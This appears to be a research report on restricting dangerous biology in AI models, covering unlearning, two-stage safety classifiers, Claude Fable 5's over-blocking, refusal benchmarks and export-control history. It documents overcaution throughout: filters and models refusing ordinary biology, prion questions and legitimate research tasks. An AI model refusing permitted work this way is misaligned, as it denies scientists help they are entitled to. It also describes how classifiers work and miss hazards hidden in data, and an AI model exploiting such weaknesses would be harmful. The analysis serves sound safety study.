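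The method runs 2,076 harmless requests through a model, finds the main directions in which the activations lie, and prevents unlearning from affecting those directions. It does this by multiplying every weight change by (I − VVᵀ), where I is the identity matrix and the columns of V are the protected directions. This factor turns any activation along those directions into zero, so the weight change has no effect on it. Protecting 95% of the harmless activity took up only about 8% of the dimensions in the layers that Ronchetti edited, which seemed to leave plenty of room for removing the harmful part.

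In the version that used further training, the share of harmful requests that Qwen3.5 4B answered fell from 22.5% to 3.9%, and the model still answered every harmless one. But its score on multiple-choice questions about hazardous cybersecurity, the subject of the forget set, fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%, so the model had become less willing to help with harmful requests but had kept most of its knowledge. SmolLM3, which almost never refused harmful requests before the training, did not start refusing them, so the method seems to strengthen refusals that a model has already learned. The harmless score counts whether the model answered, not whether the answer was right, so it could miss a loss of accuracy.

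One model, Granite 4.2 3B, did lose hazardous knowledge. Its score on the cybersecurity questions fell from 38.4% to 28.1%, but its MMLU score also fell, from 52.4% to 32.3%. Ronchetti found that MMLU scores fell wherever the hazardous score dropped substantially.

Ling and colleagues removed hazardous knowledge with less collateral damage. Most methods push the activations of forget-set texts away from their old values without controlling where they end up. The researchers' method, RA², moves each one towards the closest activations that ordinary text produces, which the later layers can still process. On the 7-billion-parameter model, it lowered the WMDP-Bio score from 63.7% to 29.8%, almost as low as RMU did, with the same effect on MMLU. When a hazardous question came first, the model answered 42.2% of ordinary questions correctly, compared with 29.5% for RMU and 55.9% for the original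 model. Reversing the direction of the push left forgetting and MMLU about the same but lowered this score to 24.0%. Much of the damage therefore comes from the choice of direction and is avoidable, although even RA² lost about a quarter of the original accuracy.

### Whether a clean boundary is possible

No method tested so far removes a dual-use subject from a trained model without also damaging knowledge of related subjects. Better methods will probably reduce the damage, but some of it has a cause that no method can remove. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) proves that, at a given step of unlearning, there is a point beyond which a model cannot forget enough without getting worse on the retain set, the material it is meant to keep. Requiring the model to forget more makes this loss harder to avoid. If the material to be forgotten is identical to the retain set, any forgetting is a loss. Knowledge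 of how to grow a virus for a live vaccine comes close to this case.

The boundary of the forget set is harder to define when a model can infer removed knowledge from what remains. If the set has to include everything a model could use to infer the target, its size depends on how well the model reasons, and it probably grows as models improve. A developer could then remove a lot of useful biology and still not be sure that the model couldn't infer the target.

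Other overlap comes from the way a particular model stores what it knows, which developers can influence. Wybitul and colleagues trained six small models on the same text, using Shilov and colleagues' method of confining biology to a small part of the network for a different fraction of each model's training. As a result, the models kept biology separate from other subjects to different degrees. The researchers then applied the same three unlearning methods to all six. For the same amount of forgetting, the ordinary model lost about four times as much on distant subjects as the models with the most separate biology under two of the methods, and 1.3 times as much under the third. For medicine, chemistry and environment, the benefit of separating biology was clear under only one method.

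The models had only 254 million parameters, and the special training may have changed more about them than the separation between subjects. If the result holds for larger models, developers could make later removal less damaging by keeping dangerous subjects separate from the start. But, as with removable modules, they would have to choose those subjects before training.

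## Blocking questions at the point of use

A developer can also leave the model's knowledge intact and screen conversations with a classifier. The developer can then change what is blocked more easily and set different limits for different customers. But this works only while the developer runs the model on its own computers, because anyone who has the weights can run them without the classifier.

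### How a classifier gets its boundary

Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language for what the classifier should allow and what it should block. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, which the treaty banning chemical weapons controls most tightly. Anthropic then uses the rules to generate examples of allowed and blocked conversations, and trains the classifier on them.

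The trained classifier scores how likely each exchange is to be harmful, and the developer blocks anything above a chosen threshold, so a lower threshold blocks more exchanges. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested several of Anthropic's classifiers, setting each threshold so that the classifier refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chatbot use.

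Bad rules and bad thresholds need different fixes. If the rules class a harmless subject as dangerous, the classifier gives questions about it high scores, and a threshold high enough to let them through would let dangerous questions through too. The developer has to rewrite the rules and retrain the classifier. The threshold matters most for borderline questions, which get intermediate scores.

Anthropic's newer classifiers check the question and then keep checking the answer as the model writes it. A single alarm stops the answer, so longer answers are more likely to be cut off by mistake. To reduce false alarms, Cunningham and colleagues trained one classifier on the average of its scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one alarming word would not be enough to trigger it.

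The developer can refuse a flagged request or use a fallback, and can also review conversations later. According to Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company keeps conversations with its Fable models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring.

### A cheap first check and a careful second one

A classifier accurate enough for difficult cases is expensive to run on every conversation. Anthropic's first generation of classifiers added almost 24% to computing costs. Developers therefore screen conversations with a cheap classifier and run the expensive one only on those it flags.

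OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, first uses "a fast, topical classifier model" to determine whether content concerns biology, according to a description that Cunningham and colleagues quote. Only content on such high-risk subjects goes on to a second classifier, which requires more computation. Anthropic's first stage instead checks for signs of a harmful exchange, so an ordinary biology question need not reach the second stage. This first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to activations that Claude already computes, so it adds almost no computation.

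Some invented figures show why two stages help. Suppose the first stage flags 98% of core questions and 5% of harmless ones. The second then flags 95% of the core questions it receives and 1% of the harmless ones. If the system blocks only what both stages flag, the results are:

- Core questions blocked: 0.98 × 0.95 = 93.1%
- Harmless questions blocked: 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.05%

The first stage can wrongly flag many harmless questions because the second stage releases nearly all of them. But it must catch the core questions, since any it misses never reach the second stage. A topic detector therefore has to recognise biology even when it comes up during another task.

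Anthropic tested its system on a month of live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025, without letting it affect the answers. The probe flagged about 5.5% of the traffic for the second stage, where a weighted average of the probe's score (weight 0.55) and the larger classifier's score (weight 0.45) determined whether the system would refuse. It would have refused 0.05% of all traffic, or about 1 in 100 of the exchanges the probe flagged.

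Cunningham and colleagues compared this system with three earlier ones. Paid testers tried to get past each one, and the third column shows the number of serious weaknesses they found.

| System | Computing cost, oldest = 100 | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for question and answer | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
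| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Checking the question and answer together improved security and reduced refusals, because an answer is easier to judge alongside the question that prompted it. More precise classifiers can therefore block fewer harmless questions without letting through more of the most dangerous information. The last system refused slightly more often than the two before it, but it was the hardest to defeat and needed by far the least computation.

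### Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), less than three months earlier the company had thought that no existing safeguards were sufficient for a model of this class, and had let only a handful of organisations use one. Questions flagged by Fable 5's biology and cybersecurity classifiers went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

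The new biology classifier covered much more than the January system, whose rules concerned weapons. Anthropic now considered the model's ability to do biology research a substantial risk in itself, so the restriction had to extend well into related knowledge.

Anthropic says it blocked almost all biology questions on purpose. A precise classifier takes time to build because it has to catch dangerous questions, allow harmless ones, and withstand people who try to get around it. Waiting for one would have delayed the release by weeks or months, while a crude classifier let everyone outside biology use the model in the meantime. The company expected many false positives and accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic.

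The false positives included very basic questions. Silicon Canals reported that Fable 5 handed over to the weaker model when asked to explain prions, the misfolded proteins behind mad cow disease. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, conceded that the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch". The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* adds that the over-blocking became a running joke and that some users' sessions stopped in the middle of harmless tasks.

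Scientists were annoyed partly because Anthropic had promoted the launch with results in drug design. According to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*, the company said the underlying model sped up parts of the process about tenfold and found promising candidates for nine of 14 protein targets. Another project dealt with the outer shells of viruses that deliver gene therapy. Anthropic warned that the ability used in this work, "in the wrong hands, could enable the design of dangerous viruses". Behnam Neyshabur, a former principal scientist at Anthropic, mocked the model for turning away people who use AI to study cancer, though part of the complaint concerned a separate restriction on AI development.

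Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post by an anonymous biologist, objects that outsiders cannot check the evidence for the restriction. Anthropic publishes the names and scores of its biological risk tests but too little of their contents to judge them by. The biologist therefore examined a different biology benchmark that Anthropic does share, and reports several errors found within an hour. One question asks which human organ a dataset came from, although the genes in it are mouse genes.

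As the biologist admits, mistakes in one benchmark do not show that the risk tests are wrong. Anthropic also has a good reason to keep the details of such tests private, but the researchers whom the restriction hinders have to take much of its justification on trust.

### The August revision and later models

On 7 August Anthropic announced a new classifier. Over several weeks, with advice from internal and external experts, its staff had rewritten the constitution to include detailed exemptions for harmless uses. They then retrained the classifier on new texts produced from the revised rules and checked that it still generally flagged harmful content and dual-use research. In the company's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the change reached Claude's own apps and developer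 platform on 6 August and was due to reach the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft later.

Fable 5 could now interpret laboratory results, discuss symptoms, teach biology and give clinicians more help. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, as did some harmless questions that fell within the safety margin. Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

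The 85% figure also gives a rough idea of which questions the original boundary had blocked. If people asked the same questions before and after the change, and the dual-use subjects stayed blocked, those subjects accounted for at most 15 of every 100 fallbacks at launch, because only 15 remained. At least 85 would have come from questions that Anthropic was willing to let its best public model answer for anyone two months later.

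Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the result more narrowly, as 85% fewer alarms on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. If that description is right, biology fallbacks as a whole could have fallen by less. Neither version suggests that researchers in the blocked subjects gained much.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Biology sent to a weaker model | Fallback for biology |
|---|---|---|---|
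| 9 June | Fable 5 | Almost all | Opus 4.8 |
| 7 August | Fable 5, revised | Dual-use research, including virology, toxicology and molecular design | Opus 5 |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | Life-science research and development | Opus 5 |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | Many questions, including research | Opus 5 |

Anthropic found that the model underlying Fable 5.1 was more capable than its predecessor in tests of chemical and biological risk, but still below the next tier in the company's safety policy. Anthropic therefore kept the existing restriction on research biology. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes strong biology safeguards for the public model and refers biomedical organisations to a verification programme.

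The restriction has also spread to a cheaper, newer model, Opus 5.5. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5.5 is capable enough in biology to need classifiers similar to Fable 5's, and it falls back to Opus 5 on the same kinds of research. Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 for most everyday work, so a restriction that began with its most powerful public model now affects ordinary users of the next most powerful one.

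### What a low refusal rate leaves out

Anthropic's first classifiers refused 0.38% of live traffic in 2025, and the two-stage system in the January 2026 paper refused 0.05%. The two-stage design probably explains only a small part of this drop, because the older kind of system refused 0.073% when Cunningham and colleagues ran it with their own thresholds.

These percentages cover everything that people ask Claude, and most of it has nothing to do with biology. A developer can therefore report a very low rate while blocking much of one field:

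share of a field blocked = overall refusal rate × the field's share of refusals ÷ the field's share of requests

In the example below, only the overall rate of 0.05% is real.

| Kind of request | Requests | Blocked | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research in virology, toxicology and molecular design | 10,000 | 3,500 | 35% |
| Other biology and medicine | 290,000 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| Everything else | 9,700,000 | 500 | 0.005% |
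| All requests | 10,000,000 | 5,000 | 0.05% |

For the research questions, the formula gives 0.05% × 70% ÷ 0.1% = 35%. The system would block more than a third of a virologist's requests of this kind, though almost nobody else would notice it. At the 2025 rate of 0.38%, it would block 38,000 requests, nearly four times the number of research questions in the example, so most of the blocked requests would have to come from ordinary biology or from outside the field.

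The launch of Fable 5 is a real example of this. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that safeguards fired in less than 5% of sessions on average, yet the company was blocking almost all biology questions at the time. If biology came up in 3% of sessions and 95% of those fell back, biology would add less than three percentage points to the total. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes an early Anthropic statement that Fable 5 performed effectively as well as the less restricted Mythos 5 in sessions without a fallback, which helped programmers but not biologists.

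Tuning a threshold on general conversation has the same weakness. Cunningham and colleagues adjusted the probe and the larger classifiers to each refuse 0.1% of WildChat, but the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often. A developer who looked only at the overall rate would have thought them equally restrictive. Refusal rates for each field would reveal the difference, and a company whose first stage detects topics already has the count of biology questions it needs to calculate the rate for biology.

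### Whether fallback makes over-blocking cheap

A fallback disrupts the user much less than a refusal when the weaker model can answer the question. For example, Opus 5 can explain cell division well to a student. Anthropic's apps switch models automatically and show a notice and a label identifying which model answered, so the switch does little more than briefly distract the student.

The switch is more disruptive in long tasks. After a fallback, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user changes it back, and the original question may then set off the classifier again. The classifier also checks files, search results and the model's stored memory of the user, so a biologist who wants help with a spreadsheet may get the weaker model because of what the spreadsheet contains.

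Businesses that build products on Claude get no automatic fallback, so a flagged request stops unless they have set one up. Anthropic also charges for biology requests that it blocks before any answer appears, to make coordinated attacks on its safeguards more expensive. It justifies the charge by saying that biology has one of the lowest false positive rates of any category. But if Anthropic measures those rates across all traffic, a company that serves biologists could still pay for many wrongly blocked requests. Safeguards can also make automated tasks fail completely. On one test of computer use, Anthropic gave Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 a score of zero for every task in which the safeguards intervened.

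An analysis that changes models halfway through is also hard to repeat, which is a problem for researchers whose results depend on a particular model. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), a guide by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, advises them to record the exact model, the time and every fallback.

The difference between the two models matters a great deal to scientists at the frontier. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design proteins that bind to 12 targets, a first step in developing many drugs. Nearly half of the designs worked, compared with the field's typical 10 to 15%. A drug developer who uses Fable 5.1 for the same task gets an answer from Opus 5 instead.

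This loss grows as the public models improve. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests AI agents on research tasks from several sciences, Opus 5 scored 29%, slightly above Fable 5, while Fable 5.2 scored about 75%. The developer cannot keep closing the gap by upgrading the fallback, because a capable enough replacement would also need restricting. Anthropic moved the biology fallback from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, but Opus 5.5 is already too capable to replace it.

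### Starting wide and narrowing later

Releasing Fable 5 with a wide block was clearly better for users than holding it back. Biologists lost nothing because they could still use the Opus models they already had, and everyone else got a better model weeks or months sooner.

Whether Anthropic should have started with a narrower restriction is harder to judge. A developer can correct a mistaken block but cannot take back dangerous help. Mistaken blocks are also easier to discover, since the people affected complain and Anthropic gives them a button for reporting errors, while a dangerous question that the classifier misses triggers no alert. Both are reasons to start with a broad restriction where the uplift is uncertain and could be large, as in research-level virology.

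They do much less to justify blocking school biology and questions about symptoms. It was clear before the public launch that a definition of "prion" is harmless, but Anthropic lacked a classifier that could tell such questions from research. Its staff produced one in several weeks of work after the launch. The company had given selected partners a model of this class months before the launch. If it had rewritten the rules then, it could probably have avoided most of the fallbacks that the August revision removed, although the same staff may have been busy making the model safe in other ways.

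If the boundary starts wide, it may also become permanent even though it was meant to be temporary. The anonymous biologist in Cremieux's post worries that regulators might require every new model to have the safeguards that Fable 5 had at launch. The broad satellite controls took about 15 years to undo.

Commercial pressure discourages this kind of blocking. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, saw users trying to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions. But the pressure is weaker when blocking affects few customers, as it does with professional biologists. Anthropic allowed everyday biology questions again within two months, but the general version still blocked much research biology in November, five months after launch. The company now proposes to check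 who these researchers are and leave the restrictions for the public roughly unchanged.

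## Tests of where models draw the line

A developer's overall refusal rate shows little about how its models handle biology questions. Outside researchers therefore write sets of questions, decide in advance which ones a model should answer, and count the mistakes. Two such tests came out in July 2026, and their results seem to conflict. Most models answered nearly every harmless question on BioTIER, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. On BioSecBench-Refusal, from the companies LatchBio and American Wetware, most AI agents refused ordinary research tasks more often than tasks with a hidden hazard.

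### Three sets of questions

Marshall and colleagues divided BioTIER's 542 prompts into 249 that models should refuse for everyone, 149 that they should answer only for verified researchers, and a harmless set of 144 that they should always answer. They defined the sets by possible harm, potential for misuse and scientific need, and then divided each set into themes. The set for verified researchers includes general methods for engineering viruses and laboratory safety paperwork, which could help someone obtain restricted materials. The harmless set covers 24 subjects with six prompts each. Ten of these subjects are deliberately close to the boundary, such as the history of weapons programmes and the evolution of pathogens. One harmless prompt asks how to tell antibodies produced by a vaccine from those produced by an infection.

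Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the prompts by hand. Each prompt went through three rounds of expert review and entered the test only if the reviewers agreed on it. The writers varied tone, length and directness so that a model could not do well just by reacting to alarming words. The researchers ran every prompt ten times on each of 52 models from ten developers, without tools or follow-up questions. Three of the tested models also judged, by majority vote, whether an answer contained what the user had asked for.

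On the 398 prompts that a public model should refuse, refusal rates ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, while Sonnet 4.6 answered the fewest, at 76.3%.

SecureBio attributes the over-blocking mainly to misjudged cases at the edge of the risky subjects. The counts for the two models that over-blocked most support this. Sonnet 4.6 consistently refused 33 harmless prompts, 23 of them from the ten subjects close to the boundary, and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 28, 21 of them from those subjects. But Sonnet 4.6 also refused 10 of the 84 prompts (12%) on subjects with no special connection to weapons, such as structural biology and protein engineering.

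Models also answered prompts that they were supposed to refuse for everyone. In one theme from this set, 36 of the 52 models answered all 12 prompts, and even Sonnet 4.6 answered half. Marshall and colleagues call the theme a blind spot and withhold its name. They may be right, but developers may instead have considered the theme and judged it less dangerous than SecureBio's experts did.

### Research tasks with a concealed hazard

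*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents, which work through a task in several steps and can open files and run programs. Fourteen specialists wrote 61 routine tasks, all adapted from published research, and 46 invented tasks with a hazard hidden in the attached data. In one routine task, the agent designs short proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, much as researchers do when they develop antivenom. In one hazardous task, the user asks for help producing a protein and supplies only a file with its sequence. The agent can discover that the protein is toxic only by analysing the file.

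The researchers ran ten models in 16 configurations, each pairing a model with a harness, the software that gives it tools and instructions. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on hazardous ones, and nearly every configuration refused the routine tasks more often. Most refusals came from the developers' filters, which can block a request before the model has read the data. OpenAI's filter, for example, blocked GPT-5.5 on 40% of the routine tasks, while the model itself declined 4%.

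Configurations that refused more routine tasks also refused more hazardous ones (correlation 0.91). Wintermute and colleagues infer that the filters react to the wording of a request, but the correlation is weak evidence for this, because a strict filter would refuse more of both kinds whatever it reacted to. The design also made the main result likely, since routine tasks often contain words such as "pathogen", while the specialists wrote the hazardous tasks to avoid obvious warning signs. The test therefore gives good evidence that filters miss hazards hidden in data, but not that they generally treat dangerous requests more leniently than safe ones.

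LatchBio sells software to biologists, so it has an interest in fewer refusals. It quotes Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, one of the paper's authors, describing his daily use of frontier AI for bioengineering as "one of frustration". BioTIER received funding from the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, the grant-maker Coefficient Giving and several AI firms, although its authors report that the funders had no role in the taxonomy, prompts or analysis. Both groups restrict access to their full question sets for safety reasons, which makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the labels are fair.

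### Why the results differ

The choice of models explains part of the difference. Nine of the ten models in BioSecBench-Refusal also appear in BioTIER, but BioTIER adds many older and smaller ones that refuse very little. Half of the 16 agent configurations use Claude models, which were the strictest in both tests. Neither test includes Claude Fable 5, which launched with almost all biology blocked.

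Work in several steps also gives a filter more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 3% of harmless steps, independently of one another. The chance that it flags at least one step in a task of 20 is

1 − 0.97²⁰ = 46%

Real mistakes probably cluster in certain tasks, which would lower this figure, but a single block can end the whole task.

But single questions can also produce high refusal rates. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 groups of three questions about protein design. Within each group, the request stays nearly the same but the target changes. The first target is an ordinary human protein. The second comes from a pathogen that requires high containment or that the World Health Organization treats as a priority. The third is a toxin or comes from an organism that is on the American select-agent list or requires the highest containment.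 A separate set of 15 prompts asks for openly harmful help.

The table compares six models on BioTIER and RefusalBench. For RefusalBench, "harmless" means the questions about human proteins and "dangerous" means the 15 openly harmful prompts.

| Model | Harmless refused, BioTIER | Harmless refused, RefusalBench | Dangerous refused, BioTIER | Dangerous refused, RefusalBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
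| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21.3% | 76.6% | 95.5% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.7% | 32.3% | 96.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | About 2% or less | 57.9% | 67.2% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 2–5% | 3.0% | 80.2% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | About 2% or less | 3.8% | 45.5% | 96.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | About 2% or less | 91.5% | Under 30% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 answered almost every harmless question in BioTIER but refused more than half of those in RefusalBench. The kind of help requested is a better explanation for this than the number of steps, since both tests use single questions. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that BioTIER's harmless prompts are generally shorter and more conceptual than its dangerous ones. RefusalBench consists of requests for practical design work. Weidener and colleagues found that the Claude models refused 10% of harmless questions about predicting a protein's structure but 84% of those about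 designing enzymes, although all the targets were human proteins without biosecurity flags. Some models therefore restrict help with doing biology much more than explanations of it, even when the target is harmless.

Kimi K2.6's results are harder to explain, because it refused nearly everything in one test and little in the other. The gap is so wide that the two groups may also have accessed the model through different services or graded its answers differently.

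The tests also differ on which work should be open. Wintermute and colleagues do not consider the routine tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal perfectly safe, and accept that some developers may choose to have their models refuse them. Many of these tasks involve the kind of dual-use research that BioTIER reserves for verified researchers, so a public model that followed BioTIER's recommendations exactly could refuse many of them.

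The remaining difference is how visible the danger is. BioTIER's prompts state the dangerous request, so a filter that reads only the text might catch it. Models can sometimes recognise a dangerous request even when the wording disguises it. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every attempt at a task whose prompt concealed its harmful purpose. A sequence file is a harder case because someone has to analyse it to find the hazard.

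Together, the results suggest that the strictest models recognise most openly dangerous questions and answer most requests for explanation. They do much worse on practical research, where they refuse a lot of legitimate work and still miss hidden hazards.

### Whether refusals follow danger

If filters miss hazards because they do not analyse the data, letting the model examine a task first might help. Wintermute and colleagues tested this by asking agents to judge whether tasks were acceptable instead of doing them. GPT-5.5 and Grok then refused 14.5 to 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, up from 13%. But in one configuration GPT-5.5 itself also refused 20% of the routine tasks, up from 4% when it was asked to do them. These figures are preliminary because the filters blocked many requests before the model could judge them.

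LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* gives more direct evidence about wording. It tests six freely available classifiers on 73 of the same tasks, with the data pasted into the text. The most sensitive one, Llama Guard 4, caught 76% of the hazardous tasks but also blocked 55% of the routine ones. Its weapons label appeared 34 times on routine tasks and three times on hazardous ones. Five of the six classifiers blocked a genetic method for controlling malaria, and four blocked a diagnostic test for Ebola. The classifiers seem to have reacted to the names of diseases. But most of them are general safety classifiers without a detailed policy on biology, so the result may not apply to the specialised ones that Anthropic and OpenAI use.

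Refusals may also depend on a subject's legality and reputation. *BioRefusalAudit* (DeLeeuw, 2026), a project built over a weekend, tested five small models on 75 biology prompts, plus some about illegal drugs. Google's Gemma 2 refused 25 to 50% of the prompts about growing psilocybin mushrooms, which have no connection to biological weapons, but none of the prompts close to biological hazards. In a related comparison, a model refused a third of the prompts about growing psilocybin but none about cannabis, which has the same status in federal law but is more widely accepted.

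This evidence is only suggestive. Each drug figure rests on three or four prompts, and Llama 3.2 showed the opposite pattern, answering the psilocybin prompts and refusing 91% of the prompts close to hazards. Gemma's zero refusals were also partly due to how DeLeeuw worded the hazard prompts. When he replaced them with 100 explicit requests, the model refused 67.

### Refusals that change within weeks

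Developers can change a filter without renaming the model. Marshall and colleagues tested four leading models in May 2026 and repeated the test on 2 July with the same prompts and grading.

| Model | Dangerous prompts refused in May | In July |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |

The share of harmless prompts that each model answered changed by no more than about two percentage points. In May, none of Gemini's refusals came from a filter outside the model, but in July almost all did. Marshall and colleagues conclude that a developer can make a model safer without making it less useful. That holds for the mostly conceptual questions in BioTIER's harmless set. BioSecBench-Refusal cannot show whether the new filter also blocked practical research, because it is unclear whether its runs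 took place before or after the change.

New versions can also refuse more harmless questions without refusing more dangerous ones. Weidener and colleagues found that refusals of harmless protein questions rose from 33% to 77% between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Opus 4.6 already refused every question in the highest-risk group, so 4.7 could not improve on that. The live version of Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench* lists a refusal rate of 57% for the next model, Opus 4.8, though with partly different judges.

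The trend towards fewer refusals continued with Opus 5. In *BioSecBench-Function*, Wang, Xu and colleagues gave agents 111 tasks that involve interpreting data on viruses, bacteria and toxins. Opus 4.8 refused 31 to 35% of its runs and Opus 5 refused 9 to 17%, depending on the harness. All of these refusals came from Anthropic's filter. Across all models tested, OpenAI's refused 31.4% of runs, Anthropic's 24.6%, Google's 3.9% and xAI's 0.68%. A lower rate is not always better, since some tasks come from dual-use research that a developer might reasonably refuse to help with.

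xAI's Grok 4.6 later changed a great deal under the same name. According to LatchBio, a newer version was the first model to refuse more than half of the hazardous tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal while completing more than half of the routine ones. It did so almost entirely by its own reasoning, and it recognised dangerous material even in mislabelled files. This shows that a model can improve on both measures at once, although a model that clears the 50% mark may still miss nearly half of the hazards.

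### Who decides what counts as dangerous

A model's score can change completely with the definition of danger. Weidener and colleagues measure how well a model separates dangerous from harmless prompts with Youden's J:

J = share of dangerous prompts refused − share of harmless prompts refused

A model that perfectly separates dangerous prompts from harmless ones scores 1, and one that refuses both equally often scores 0. The same answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro get very different scores depending on which prompts count as dangerous. If they are the prompts about toxins and tightly regulated organisms, it scores 0.170 − 0.038 = 0.13, which the researchers class as poor. If they are the 15 openly harmful prompts, it scores 0.960 − 0.038 = 0.92, close to the top of the live table.

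The lower score depends on counting a listed target as dangerous whatever the user wants to do with it. One question in that group asks for a protein that binds tightly to a bacterial toxin, which could be a first step towards an antidote. Like the broad control lists, this definition makes no distinction between making a toxin and neutralising it.

BioTIER relies on expert judgement instead. Marshall and colleagues name the authors who wrote and approved prompts, but they do not name the other specialists or report how often reviewers disagreed before reaching consensus. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether a model that differs from BioTIER on a tenth of the borderline prompts is badly calibrated or differs about as much as a second panel of experts would. Requiring consensus also tends to remove the most disputed cases, so the boundary in the test probably looks sharper than it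 does to biologists in general.

Refusal counts also do not show whether a refusal prevented harm. Marshall and colleagues treat their score as a limit on the information a model gives out, not as a measure of uplift, since an answer to a dangerous question may be wrong or useless. A refused user can also try another model, and only 10 of the 398 prompts were consistently refused by all 52 models. The effect on legitimate users is just as uncertain, because a refused scientist might lose a minute rewording the question or abandon the work. A trial could measure both effects by giving some participants a model with its safeguards and others the same model without them. Active Site's laboratory trial could not do this, because the developers' classifiers were off for everyone.

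## Catch-all controls and restriction by purpose

A restriction by subject treats someone who makes a toxin and someone who neutralises it alike. Export law supplements its lists with catch-all controls, which restrict items by purpose. Under these controls, an unlisted item requires a licence only if the exporter knows of a forbidden use or the government has told the exporter of one, so most buyers can get the item without a licence.

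### Why lists were not enough

*"Catch All" Controls* (Nilsson, 2000) gives the history from inside the US Commerce Department. During the 1970s, American officials realised that other countries could build weapons of mass destruction with common goods that needed no licence. They introduced the first catch-all controls in the early 1980s, for nuclear uses only. Iraq then used simple dual-use goods to make missiles and chemical and biological weapons. Meanwhile, the American list of controlled goods was shrinking as the Cold War ended. The department processed 175,000 individual licences in 1980 and fewer than 13,000 in 1999, so many more goods could leave the country unchecked.

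In 1990, Iraq was due to receive four American furnaces it had ordered, supposedly to make artificial limbs for war victims. The Wisconsin Project's *Weak U.S. Export Controls Contribute to Iraqi WMD Efforts*, testimony from a group that tracks the spread of weapons, explains that the furnaces far exceeded this need and would have made an excellent production line for atomic bomb and missile parts. The licensing system no longer blocked the sale, because the United States and its allies had dropped controls on thirty categories of equipment on 1 July. The White House stopped the shipment when the furnaces were already in crates.

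President George H. W. Bush's government announced the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative on 13 December 1990 (Wisconsin Project, *Sensitive U.S. Exports to WMD Procurement Agents in Iraq*). The initiative lengthened the control list, putting 50 chemicals under worldwide control, and separately required licences for exports that might be related to weapons development (White House statement, American Presidency Project). The government then pressed its allies to adopt similar controls (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1991). The European Community set up its first common rules on dual-use exports in December 1994.

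Unlisted goods were only part of the problem. Asking about purpose also achieves little unless officials are prepared to doubt the answer. The Wisconsin Project's *Licensing Mass Destruction* reports that the Commerce Department licensed more than $1.5 billion of sensitive exports to Iraq between 1985 and 1990. Officials approved these sales even though the department's records listed the buyer and claimed use of each item. West Germany did no better. The Washington Institute's *Preventing Iraq's Rearmament* recounts that American officials apparently began complaining in 1984 about German companies' central role in Iraq's chemical weapons programme, and that the companies continued for years.

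### The American rule

BIS's *Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses* is a section of part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations, a part that also covers nuclear weapons, missiles and some military uses. The section requires a licence for any item under the regulations, listed or not, if the exporter knows that someone will use it to design, develop, produce or stockpile chemical or biological weapons anywhere in the world. According to Nilsson, more than 95% of American exports were unlisted in 2000, so the rule covers a very wide range of goods but leaves nearly all trade in them alone. A related rule forbids Americans from knowingly supporting such weapons programmes, even with goods from another country.

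BIS defines "knowledge" broadly, to include awareness of a "high probability" that something is true or will happen. Investigators can infer this awareness if an exporter consciously disregarded known facts or deliberately avoided learning them. According to the law blog Compliance & Enforcement, this standard has been in the regulations since 1996. In 2004 BIS proposed adding the standard of what a reasonable person would know, which would have made it easier to hold careless exporters responsible.

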